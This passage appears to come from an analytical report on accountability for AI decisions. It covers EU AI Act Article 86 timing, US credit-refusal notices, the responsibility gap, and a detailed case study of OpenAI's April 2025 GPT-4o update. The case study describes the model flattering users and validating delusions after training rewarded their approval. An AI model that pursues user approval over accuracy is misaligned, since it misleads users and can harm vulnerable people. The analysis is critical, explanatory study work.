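CK could get her explanation from the company that scored her. Under Article 86, she would have had to ask the phone operator instead, and she would have had a right to an explanation only if the system was on the list. The loan applicant would ask the bank under either right, because the bank runs the scoring tool itself. A good answer under Article 86 would tell the applicant that an assistant retrieved a credit file and drafted the letter, that an officer reviewed the draft, and that the main reason for the refusal was a risk of 11 percent.

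Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The applicant would rely mainly on the GDPR if the officer's review was a formality, and on Article 86 if it was genuine. Neither right entitles her to the minutes of the committee that approved the assistant. She would probably need a regulator's investigation or a lawsuit to learn who accepted the risk.

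### Does Article 86 apply yet?

The 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out the resulting dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
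| 2 August 2026 | Everything without a date of its own |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Main duties for high-risk systems in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

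On a literal reading, the amendment did not defer Article 86. The consolidated text in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the general date, with exceptions. The exception for high-risk systems covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. None of the exceptions mentions Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so it would have applied since August.

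But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which makes the systems on the list high-risk, is in one of the deferred sections. A bank could argue that no system on the list counts as high-risk before December 2027. The applicant could reply that the list is already public, and that legislators who deferred three named sections would have named Article 86 too if they had meant to defer it.

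The transitional rule in Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle for her. It exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before "the date of application of Chapter III", unless the design changes significantly from then on. If that date is 2 December 2027, the exemption covers every credit-scoring system now in use, and would continue after that date for any system that isn't significantly redesigned. However, Chapter III has no single date of application, because one of its sections has applied since August 2025 and another since August 2026. The European Parliament and Council also say the exemption is meant to give providers time, whereas Article 86 binds deployers.

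It is therefore unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 today. The literal argument that it has started to apply seems sound, but the transitional rule may leave almost no systems for it to cover. An applicant with a complaint in December 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR and cite Article 86 as a second ground.

### Duties that produce evidence for later

Three other duties in the Act create records that an investigator could use. All three are in the deferred sections, so a bank with a credit-scoring system does not yet have to comply with them.

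The first concerns the automatic event logs of high-risk systems. Deployers generally have to keep any logs they control for at least six months, and banks keep them as part of the records that financial law requires. A log might show that the officer opened the draft at 11:42 and signed it 40 seconds later. That would be good evidence that she didn't check the file, but it wouldn't show why she didn't.

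A bank that uses AI to judge creditworthiness also has to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment describes how the bank will use the system, whom it may affect, the likely harms, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the bank will do if a harm occurs. Blame often depends on what people foresaw, so this can be the most revealing document. If it lists "assistant retrieves another customer's file" as a risk and "officer checks each draft" as the safeguard, the bank knew of the danger and relied on the officer to prevent it. If the risk is missing, an investigator can ask why nobody thought of it, since it is common for two customers to have the same name.

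The third duty is human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override an output and stop the system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties provide a standard for judging the officer's position. Part of the fault lies in the design if the provider's screen could not display credit files, but the bank is at fault if it switched that option off to save time.

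### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American law has required lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s, under rules that do not mention AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

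The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that refuses someone because of a consumer credit report to name the agency that supplied it. The person can then get a free copy of the report from the agency and dispute any errors.

In the loan case, a notice might give the reason as "excessive obligations in relation to income", a stock phrase from the regulation's sample form. The applicant's own credit report would show no such debts, which would suggest that the bank had used someone else's report.

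These rules apply whether a clerk, a formula or a language model made the decision. Nobody has to establish that a system is high-risk or that an officer's review was genuine. But the reasons can be very uninformative, since the official commentary on Regulation B doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender with a complex model may also use feature attribution to choose the reasons, and different attribution methods can produce different reasons. An applicant learns more from the American notice about the data than about the procedure, and learns nothing about who chose the procedure.

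### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that learning systems can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias gave the argument its name in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). In outline, it runs:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. A learning system acts on what it has learned, so its developers and operators can't fully control or predict its behaviour.
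3. They are therefore not to blame for some of the harm it does.
4. The system is not to blame either, because it is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame.
5. Nobody, then, is to blame for some harms that would be somebody's fault if a person had done the same thing.

The usual reply is that people can be responsible for harm without foreseeing each case. Suppose the bank's tests show that the assistant drafts a letter from the wrong file in 2 of every 1,000 cases, and the bank handles 20,000 applications a year. The bank can't predict which applicants will be affected, but it can predict about 40 wrong drafts a year. A bottling plant that skips its inspections is in the same position, because it doesn't know which bottle will contain broken glass. People who deploy something they can't predict in detail are still responsible for deciding to deploy it and for the checks they put around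 it. They are also responsible for what they failed to find out, because otherwise a bank could escape blame by never running a test.

In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), the philosopher Deborah Johnson argues that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on how people choose to design technology and who they decide will answer for it, and that complexity alone does not create one.

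A defender of the gap can respond that being to blame for a risk is different from being to blame for a particular harm. If two banks run the same assistant with the same care and only one wrongly refuses an applicant, it seems odd to blame that bank more than the other. This is a fair point about blame, but the law can make that bank compensate the applicant without blaming it. The gap is then limited to harm of a kind that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Such harm may occur with very capable agents, but the loan refusal is not an example, because mixing up two customers is a familiar mistake.

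### Many hands and the nearest human

Responsibility can also be hard to assign when every cause is foreseeable. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on public officials. When many people contribute to a result, it may be difficult even in principle to identify one who is responsible for it.

In the loan case, the engineer might have matched files by name, and the committee might have approved the assistant, because both expected officers to compare addresses. The manager set the quota believing that the software had already matched the files correctly, and the officer believed it too. Each relied on a check that someone else was supposed to make. This problem would arise just as easily with paper files, whereas the responsibility gap comes from unpredictable machines. Better predictions of the model's behaviour would not help, but the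 bank could solve much of the problem by assigning the address check to a named person and giving that person time for it.

When many people have contributed to an event, blame may fall on whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can similarly protect a technology's reputation by absorbing the blame when a complex system they had limited control over fails.

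One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots handled the plane badly, and much of the public discussion focused on their errors. She points to the automation, which had left pilots with little practice in flying by hand and then returned control to them at a difficult moment.

The 2018 Uber crash shows that a person in what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone" can still be partly at fault. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators concluded that she had been distracted by her phone. They also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and failing to supervise its drivers properly. Elish's idea is most useful here as a warning against placing nearly all the blame on the driver.

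The same warning applies to human oversight. A bank can have an officer sign off at the end of the process, blame her for every error because she signed, and leave the quota unchanged. The AI Act requires that overseers have authority and support, but this gives partial protection only if investigators ask what the officer could actually have done.

### A risk framework tested on simulated staff

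Many organisations try to settle responsibilities in advance by adopting a framework. The best known in the United States is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the country's standards agency. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, tested how well the framework might work in consumer lending. They used a language model, GPT-5.5, to play four roles: an enterprise executive, a line executive, a middle manager, and a system owner who looks after the AI system day to day. Each role had to apply the framework to either a conventional model that produces risk scores or a language-model "copilot" that, much like the bank's assistant, helps staff assess applications.

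The roles faced three problems: a poorly justified refusal, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, and a drift towards over-reliance on the system. Each of the 24 combinations ran five times, producing 120 responses. A language model then scored every response against fixed criteria.

All 120 responses showed a full understanding of the assigned role and of who was in charge of what. Only 57 showed "governance value", which required a concern to reach someone with the power to act and return as a decision staff could carry out. The enterprise executive achieved this in all 30 responses, the line executive in 18, the middle manager in 6 and the system owner in 3.

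| | Scoring model | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 60 | 60 |
| The framework fully fitted the system | 60 | 33 |
| Governance value | 27 | 30 |
| Plausible reduction of risk | 17 | 5 |

Simons and Broniatowski attribute the difference between the two systems to where the risk arises. A scoring model has thresholds and error rates that staff can monitor and adjust. With a copilot, much of the risk comes from how people use its suggestions, which no setting controls directly. When the problem was over-reliance on the copilot, none of the 20 responses earned full credit for reducing risk, although in 16 of them the framework fully fitted the system.

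The study involved no real employees, and its design produces some of the pattern. The criteria reward a connection to authority, which executives have by definition. A response could count as reducing risk only if it also showed governance value, so the scoring guaranteed that none would count as reducing risk without it. Running the same prompt five times shows how consistently GPT-5.5 answers, but adds little evidence about organisations. Simons and Broniatowski present the work as a way to find weak points and recommend repeating it with people.

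The result is still a plausible hypothesis about the bank. The officer knows that four and a half minutes is too short, the manager could lower the quota, and the committee could suspend the assistant. To test it with real staff, researchers could plant a mismatched file among the morning's drafts and record whether the officer reports it, who hears about it, and how long it takes someone to change the quota.

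## One failure explained at every layer, and what technical work left unsettled

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the chatbot excessively flattering. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through answers that look better without being better. When a user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

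OpenAI published two accounts of its own, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April 2025 and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. Willison (2025), a software developer, called the first "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails.

### Five days in April

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases an update to GPT-4o that its staff call GG |
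| Thursday 24 April | The rollout of the next update, HH, begins |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete, and chief executive Sam Altman announces improved "intelligence and personality" |
| Sunday 27 April | After a weekend of complaints, OpenAI decides to withdraw HH and changes ChatGPT's system prompt late at night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore GG, which takes about 24 hours |
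| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first account |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its second account |

### What changed in training

OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good responses and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, and several reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. For HH, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

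Invented numbers show how a useful signal can do damage. An honest reply scores 0.80 on the main signal and 0.50 on user approval. A flattering reply scores 0.60 and 0.90. If *λ* is the share of the total weight that goes to approval, the two replies earn

honest: (1 − *λ*) × 0.80 + *λ* × 0.50 = 0.80 − 0.30*λ*

flattering: (1 − *λ*) × 0.60 + *λ* × 0.90 = 0.60 + 0.30*λ*

Training favours the honest reply as long as *λ* is below one third. Raising *λ* from 0 to 0.2 seems safe, because the honest reply still scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. A second increase of the same size would also seem safe by itself, but together they raise *λ* to 0.4, and the flattering reply then scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

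According to OpenAI, changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others, had each looked beneficial. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI admitted adding the new signal, but the signal's role as a cause is an inference. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and in its second it called the combined explanation an "early assessment". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more definitely that teams examined the ingredients of HH and found that it gave too much weight to exchanges users liked.

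OpenAI could test the explanation by retraining the model without the thumbs signal and measuring how much flattery remained. Neither account reports such an experiment. Even if only the three named changes mattered, OpenAI would have eight combinations to compare, from none of the changes to all three. Testing each change separately and then all of them together would leave the three pairs of changes untested.

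### Flattery inside a model

OpenAI published no evidence from GPT-4o's activations, so anything about the mechanism inside HH has to come from studies of other models.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, followed a user's stated opinion through the models' computation. For example, a user might ask for the capital of Australia and add that they think it is Sydney. The opinion reaches the model's activations at the last token of the prompt before the model retrieves an answer, and biases what it retrieves. A few attention heads, which copy information between tokens, carry the opinion there. When the researchers disabled these heads, the models agreed with false opinions much less often, and their factual accuracy stayed largely the same.

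Praise seems to work differently from agreement. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found separate directions in the activations for sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement. Steering a model along one direction changed that behaviour without changing the other two. If a developer stops a model from accepting false facts, it may therefore still praise bad business plans.

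The divisions also vary between models. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained probes and steering vectors on sycophancy about facts and tested them on sycophancy about opinions, and vice versa. Some models represented the two similarly, while others represented them more distinctly. It is therefore unknown which representations the April training strengthened. OpenAI's description of HH covers flattery, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, and these behaviours may not share a mechanism.

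### Tests that rewarded the same thing

Before the launch, OpenAI ran prepared tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, along with safety tests focused mostly on malicious users. Expert staff also talked to the model in what the company calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users.

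The prepared tests generally looked good. In the A/B test, users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. But OpenAI admits that no test in its launch process tracked sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged it. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. A simple version would show the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a rival's, and compare the two assessments.

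The A/B test had another weakness, which OpenAI doesn't spell out in its accounts. The test measured user approval partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used as a reward signal in training. If users rate flattery highly, a model that learns to flatter will do better in both training and the test, so the test can't reveal the fault. Ulurmak and Kurban treat such cases as a gap between the proxy developers measure and the target they care about, and warn that a symptom alone doesn't identify the mechanism behind the gap. Here, though, OpenAI's description of both procedures makes the shared proxy fairly clear.

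HH also stood out among the final candidates partly because it brought people back, though the Times investigation doesn't report that OpenAI trained it to do so. Choosing the candidate with the most return visits favours whatever causes them, even if training never rewarded return visits.

### Memory and instructions

User feedback and memory affected ChatGPT in different ways. Thumbs-up ratings changed the model's parameters, so they affected every user, including people who had never rated a response. Memory added ChatGPT's stored notes about a user to that user's later prompts, so it affected only that person.

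OpenAI wrote that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Memory could have this effect if a note such as "the user believes he has discovered a new branch of mathematics" puts an opinion into every later conversation, where the model can agree with it. Chen, Ying and colleagues identified attention heads that might carry such an opinion, but they studied opinions that users stated explicitly. To find out what memory contributed to one reply, OpenAI would have to run HH on the stored prompt with and without the notes.

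OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night and wrote that the change reduced much of the harm, but gave no figures. Even if the change worked well, this would not show that the old prompt had caused the problem, because an instruction can suppress a tendency that training produced.

### Effects on users

Users soon complained of absurd praise. More serious harm is much harder to connect with HH, because HH was available for only about five days and the first signs came earlier, in March, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died.

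In one of the best-known cases, Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. HH cannot have contributed to his death, because its rollout began thirteen days later. His parents have gone to court over whether earlier versions of GPT-4o contributed.

Studies of other systems and periods support a general link between flattery and harm. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found that sycophantic models misled novices trying to solve problems. In an earlier month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That result doesn't show whether heavy use led to worse outcomes or unhappy people used the chatbot more.

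The number of people HH harmed is unknown. OpenAI might have been able to estimate it, since the A/B test had created groups with and without HH. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, was responsible for the vibe check. A member of the team told the Times that HH had felt off because it did too much to keep the conversation going and validated users in exaggerated language. In its second account, OpenAI confirmed that some expert testers had doubts and that it launched HH anyway because users had liked it. It said this was "the wrong call".

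The sources conflict on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both statements could be true if staff used the word on Slack but not in their test reports. The dated messages, which would show what the team knew before the launch, are not public.

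Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither OpenAI's accounts nor the Times investigation identifies who weighed the doubts against the metrics and made the final decision. They also don't show whether the testers could have blocked the launch.

### Agreement, conflict and missing evidence

| Layer | Established | Inferred | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal mechanisms | Training included a new signal from user ratings | The signal, combined with other changes, made HH more flattering | Which representations the training strengthened |
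| Behaviour under test | No launch test tracked sycophancy | The A/B test favoured flattery | Whether a sycophancy test would have stopped the launch |
| Information and tool use | OpenAI changed the system prompt before it restored GG | Memory made some conversations more sycophantic | How much the new system prompt helped |
| Downstream effects | Users complained, and some people had crises while using ChatGPT in 2025 | Flattery made some of these crises worse | How many people HH harmed |
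| Governance and responsibility | OpenAI launched HH despite testers' doubts | Staff could have recognised the problem before the launch | Who decided, and who is legally liable |

The training, the A/B test and the launch decision all gave heavy weight to what users liked at the time. This agreement makes OpenAI's explanation more credible, but not as much as three independent findings would, because nearly all the evidence comes from OpenAI or its staff.

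The favourable A/B results may be consistent with the public complaints, because the test averaged over many users, whereas the complaints came from the most vocal. People may also enjoy flattering answers at first but tire of them with repetition, which would fit OpenAI's admission that it had not considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

A more important conflict concerns GG, the version that OpenAI restored. The company described it as more balanced, but Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". The new reward signal may explain why HH was more flattering than GG, but it can't explain why GG was itself too flattering. OpenAI has published a much fuller explanation of the difference between the two versions than of GG's own flattery, although far more people used GG, and for much longer.

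The remedies addressed different layers:

| Measure | Layer it addressed |
|---|---|
| New system prompt | Information and tool use |
| Return to GG | Internal mechanisms, by replacing the whole model |
| More weight on long-term satisfaction in training | Internal mechanisms |
| Sycophancy tests before each launch | Behaviour under test |
| An optional early trial for interested users | Behaviour under test, and partly downstream effects |
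| Power to block a launch because of testers' doubts | Governance and responsibility |
| Public notice of small updates and their known limits | Governance and responsibility |
| Searches for signs of self-harm, reminders to take breaks and alerts to parents (later in 2025) | Downstream effects |

OpenAI restored GG rather than an older version because it didn't want to lose recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback removed the flattery HH had added but kept whatever had made GG flattering. The measures aimed most directly at harm to users came months after the withdrawal.

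### Can technical work complete the explanation?

Many of the gaps in this case are technical. With HH, the training records and enough computing power, engineers could find out which signal mattered and how often the model flattered people. But there is an argument that technical work could never complete the explanation:

1. The effects of a deployed system depend on facts outside it.
2. How much risk is acceptable is a value choice.
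3. Responsibility depends on people's roles and duties.
4. Technical work alone therefore cannot fully explain a failure of a deployed system.

#### Facts outside the system

The same praise can amuse one person and harm another who is losing touch with reality. Mental health professionals told the Times that people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5 to 15 percent of the population, were among the most vulnerable. Studying GPT-4o's parameters could not show how many of these people would use it or what they would do after a conversation.

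But field trials are technical work too, and they measure such effects. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, enough to detect even rare harms. In a later sample, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users. If a new version raised this share to 0.08 percent, a trial with about 1.2 million people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Both groups together would make up less than 1 percent of weekly users. The same increase across all weekly users would affect 50,000 more people.

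The objection is right that the first premise shows the limits of studying the model, not of technical work as a whole. But a trial measures only the outcomes that somebody chose. OpenAI's A/B test, for example, was a field trial, and it seems to have correctly shown that users liked HH. A trial also estimates an average effect. To judge whether ChatGPT made the difference for one person, an investigator needs to know about that person's health, family and other sources of help, and much of this information comes from people who knew them.

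#### Acceptable risk

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, saying the new model had made significant progress in reducing sycophancy and emotional reliance (Fortune, 2025). Many users complained that they had lost a companion. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that Altman quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying customers and in October promised a version with a personality more like GPT-4o's. Tests can show that one version validates delusions less often and that people enjoy the other more, but not how much enjoyment would justify one more person's crisis.

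The best reply is that better measurement can leave little to decide. In April, OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the company didn't need to debate whether it was bad. But it had no measurement of how sycophantic HH was. A clear result might have persuaded everyone to delay the launch without changing anyone's values.

That is probably right about April, but staff had to decide without the result. Let *p* be the probability that the testers' doubts are justified, *H* the harm from launching a bad version, and *D* the cost of delaying a good one. Delay is the better choice if

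*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

If *p* is 0.2, *H* has to be more than four times *D*. Tests can improve the estimate of *p*, and trials can show what *H* and *D* consist of. But *H* may include a few people's psychotic episodes, while *D* includes slightly worse help with homework for millions. Somebody has to decide how much each counts before anyone can compare them. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) proposes AI systems in which people write down the assumptions behind a decision in advance. Leonelli considers the question of who may do this, and by what authority, to be an institutional one rather than an engineering one.

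The second premise still supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because it is about whether the launch was justified and the conclusion is about why the failure happened. "OpenAI launched HH because it trusted the metrics more than the testers" is a factual claim that an investigator can confirm without deciding whether the company was right.

But the evidence for that claim comes from people and documents. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguish two obstacles to understanding a model. It may be inscrutable, because its rules are too complex to follow, or nonintuitive, because people can follow the rules but can't see why they make sense, or both. Most explanation methods address inscrutability. To judge whether the rules are justified, people often also need to know why the developers built the model as they did, so Selbst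 and Barocas recommend that developers document their choices.

A complete map of how HH came to praise the cereal cafe would not explain why OpenAI had rewarded thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI's second account gives the sensible reason that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Retraining the model with other signals would show what the choice did, but not which alternatives the staff considered or why they rejected them.

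#### Roles and duties

Whether someone is responsible for a failure depends partly on what they could have foreseen, and technical records can be excellent evidence of that. According to the Raine family's complaint, as summarised by Tech Policy Press, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. If those figures are right, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that its systems had not detected the danger.

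Evidence from inside a model could serve the same purpose. A developer that watched a direction for sycophantic praise grow stronger during training could hardly call the resulting flattery unforeseeable. The studies of these directions came after HH, so they don't show what OpenAI should have known in April 2025. Anthropic's 2022 sycophancy test is stronger evidence on that point because it shows that a developer could have measured the problem. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

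Yet the logs do not show who had a duty to read them. OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, rather than people in distress. Its staff might cite that focus to explain why nobody reacted, while a court might treat it as the company's mistake. The record of flagged messages is the same either way, so the objection does not refute the third premise.

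Courts have not settled these questions. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). On 14 October, eight state attorneys general filed further lawsuits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite sycophancy as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. Training records can show that OpenAI rewarded approval, but emails and testimony are better evidence of whether it meant to create dependence. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

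Full disclosure might not have settled more. In *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that people can see inside a system without understanding it, and that disclosure changes little if those who receive it have no power to act. They also point out that systems change, so a view of one version may soon be out of date. They recommend looking across a whole system, including its people and institutions, as well as inside it.

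The GPT-4o case supports much of this. In its second account, OpenAI told users how the training worked but gave them no say in the next set of reward signals. Outsiders can't check the explanation on HH because OpenAI withdrew that model. But disclosure did give some people a way to act. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The admission matters in the lawsuit because a court can hold the company accountable for it.

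The argument's conclusion therefore depends on what counts as technical work. If the term covers only the study of a model and its software, the first premise is enough to establish the conclusion. If it also covers field trials and log analysis, technical work can contribute at every layer. It would still leave out why people chose as they did, which investigators learn from documents and testimony, and what those people should have done.

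| Layer | Technical work can settle | It can only inform | It cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal mechanisms | Whether a given representation affects a response, if researchers have access to the model | Whether the same mechanism will matter in a new setting | What the model should have learned to value |
| Behaviour under test | How often a version flatters people on a defined set of prompts, within a margin of error | How often it will do so in real use | How much flattery is too much |
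| Information and tool use | What a stored prompt contained, and whether removing a memory changes the response | Whether the user understood what the system remembered | Whether the company should have used that memory |
| Downstream effects | The average effect on a chosen outcome in a sound trial | Whether the system contributed to one person's crisis | How to weigh serious harm to a few against small benefits to many |
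| Governance and responsibility | When a version went live, and which warnings the software recorded | What staff knew or could have foreseen | Who had a duty to act, and what they owe the people harmed |
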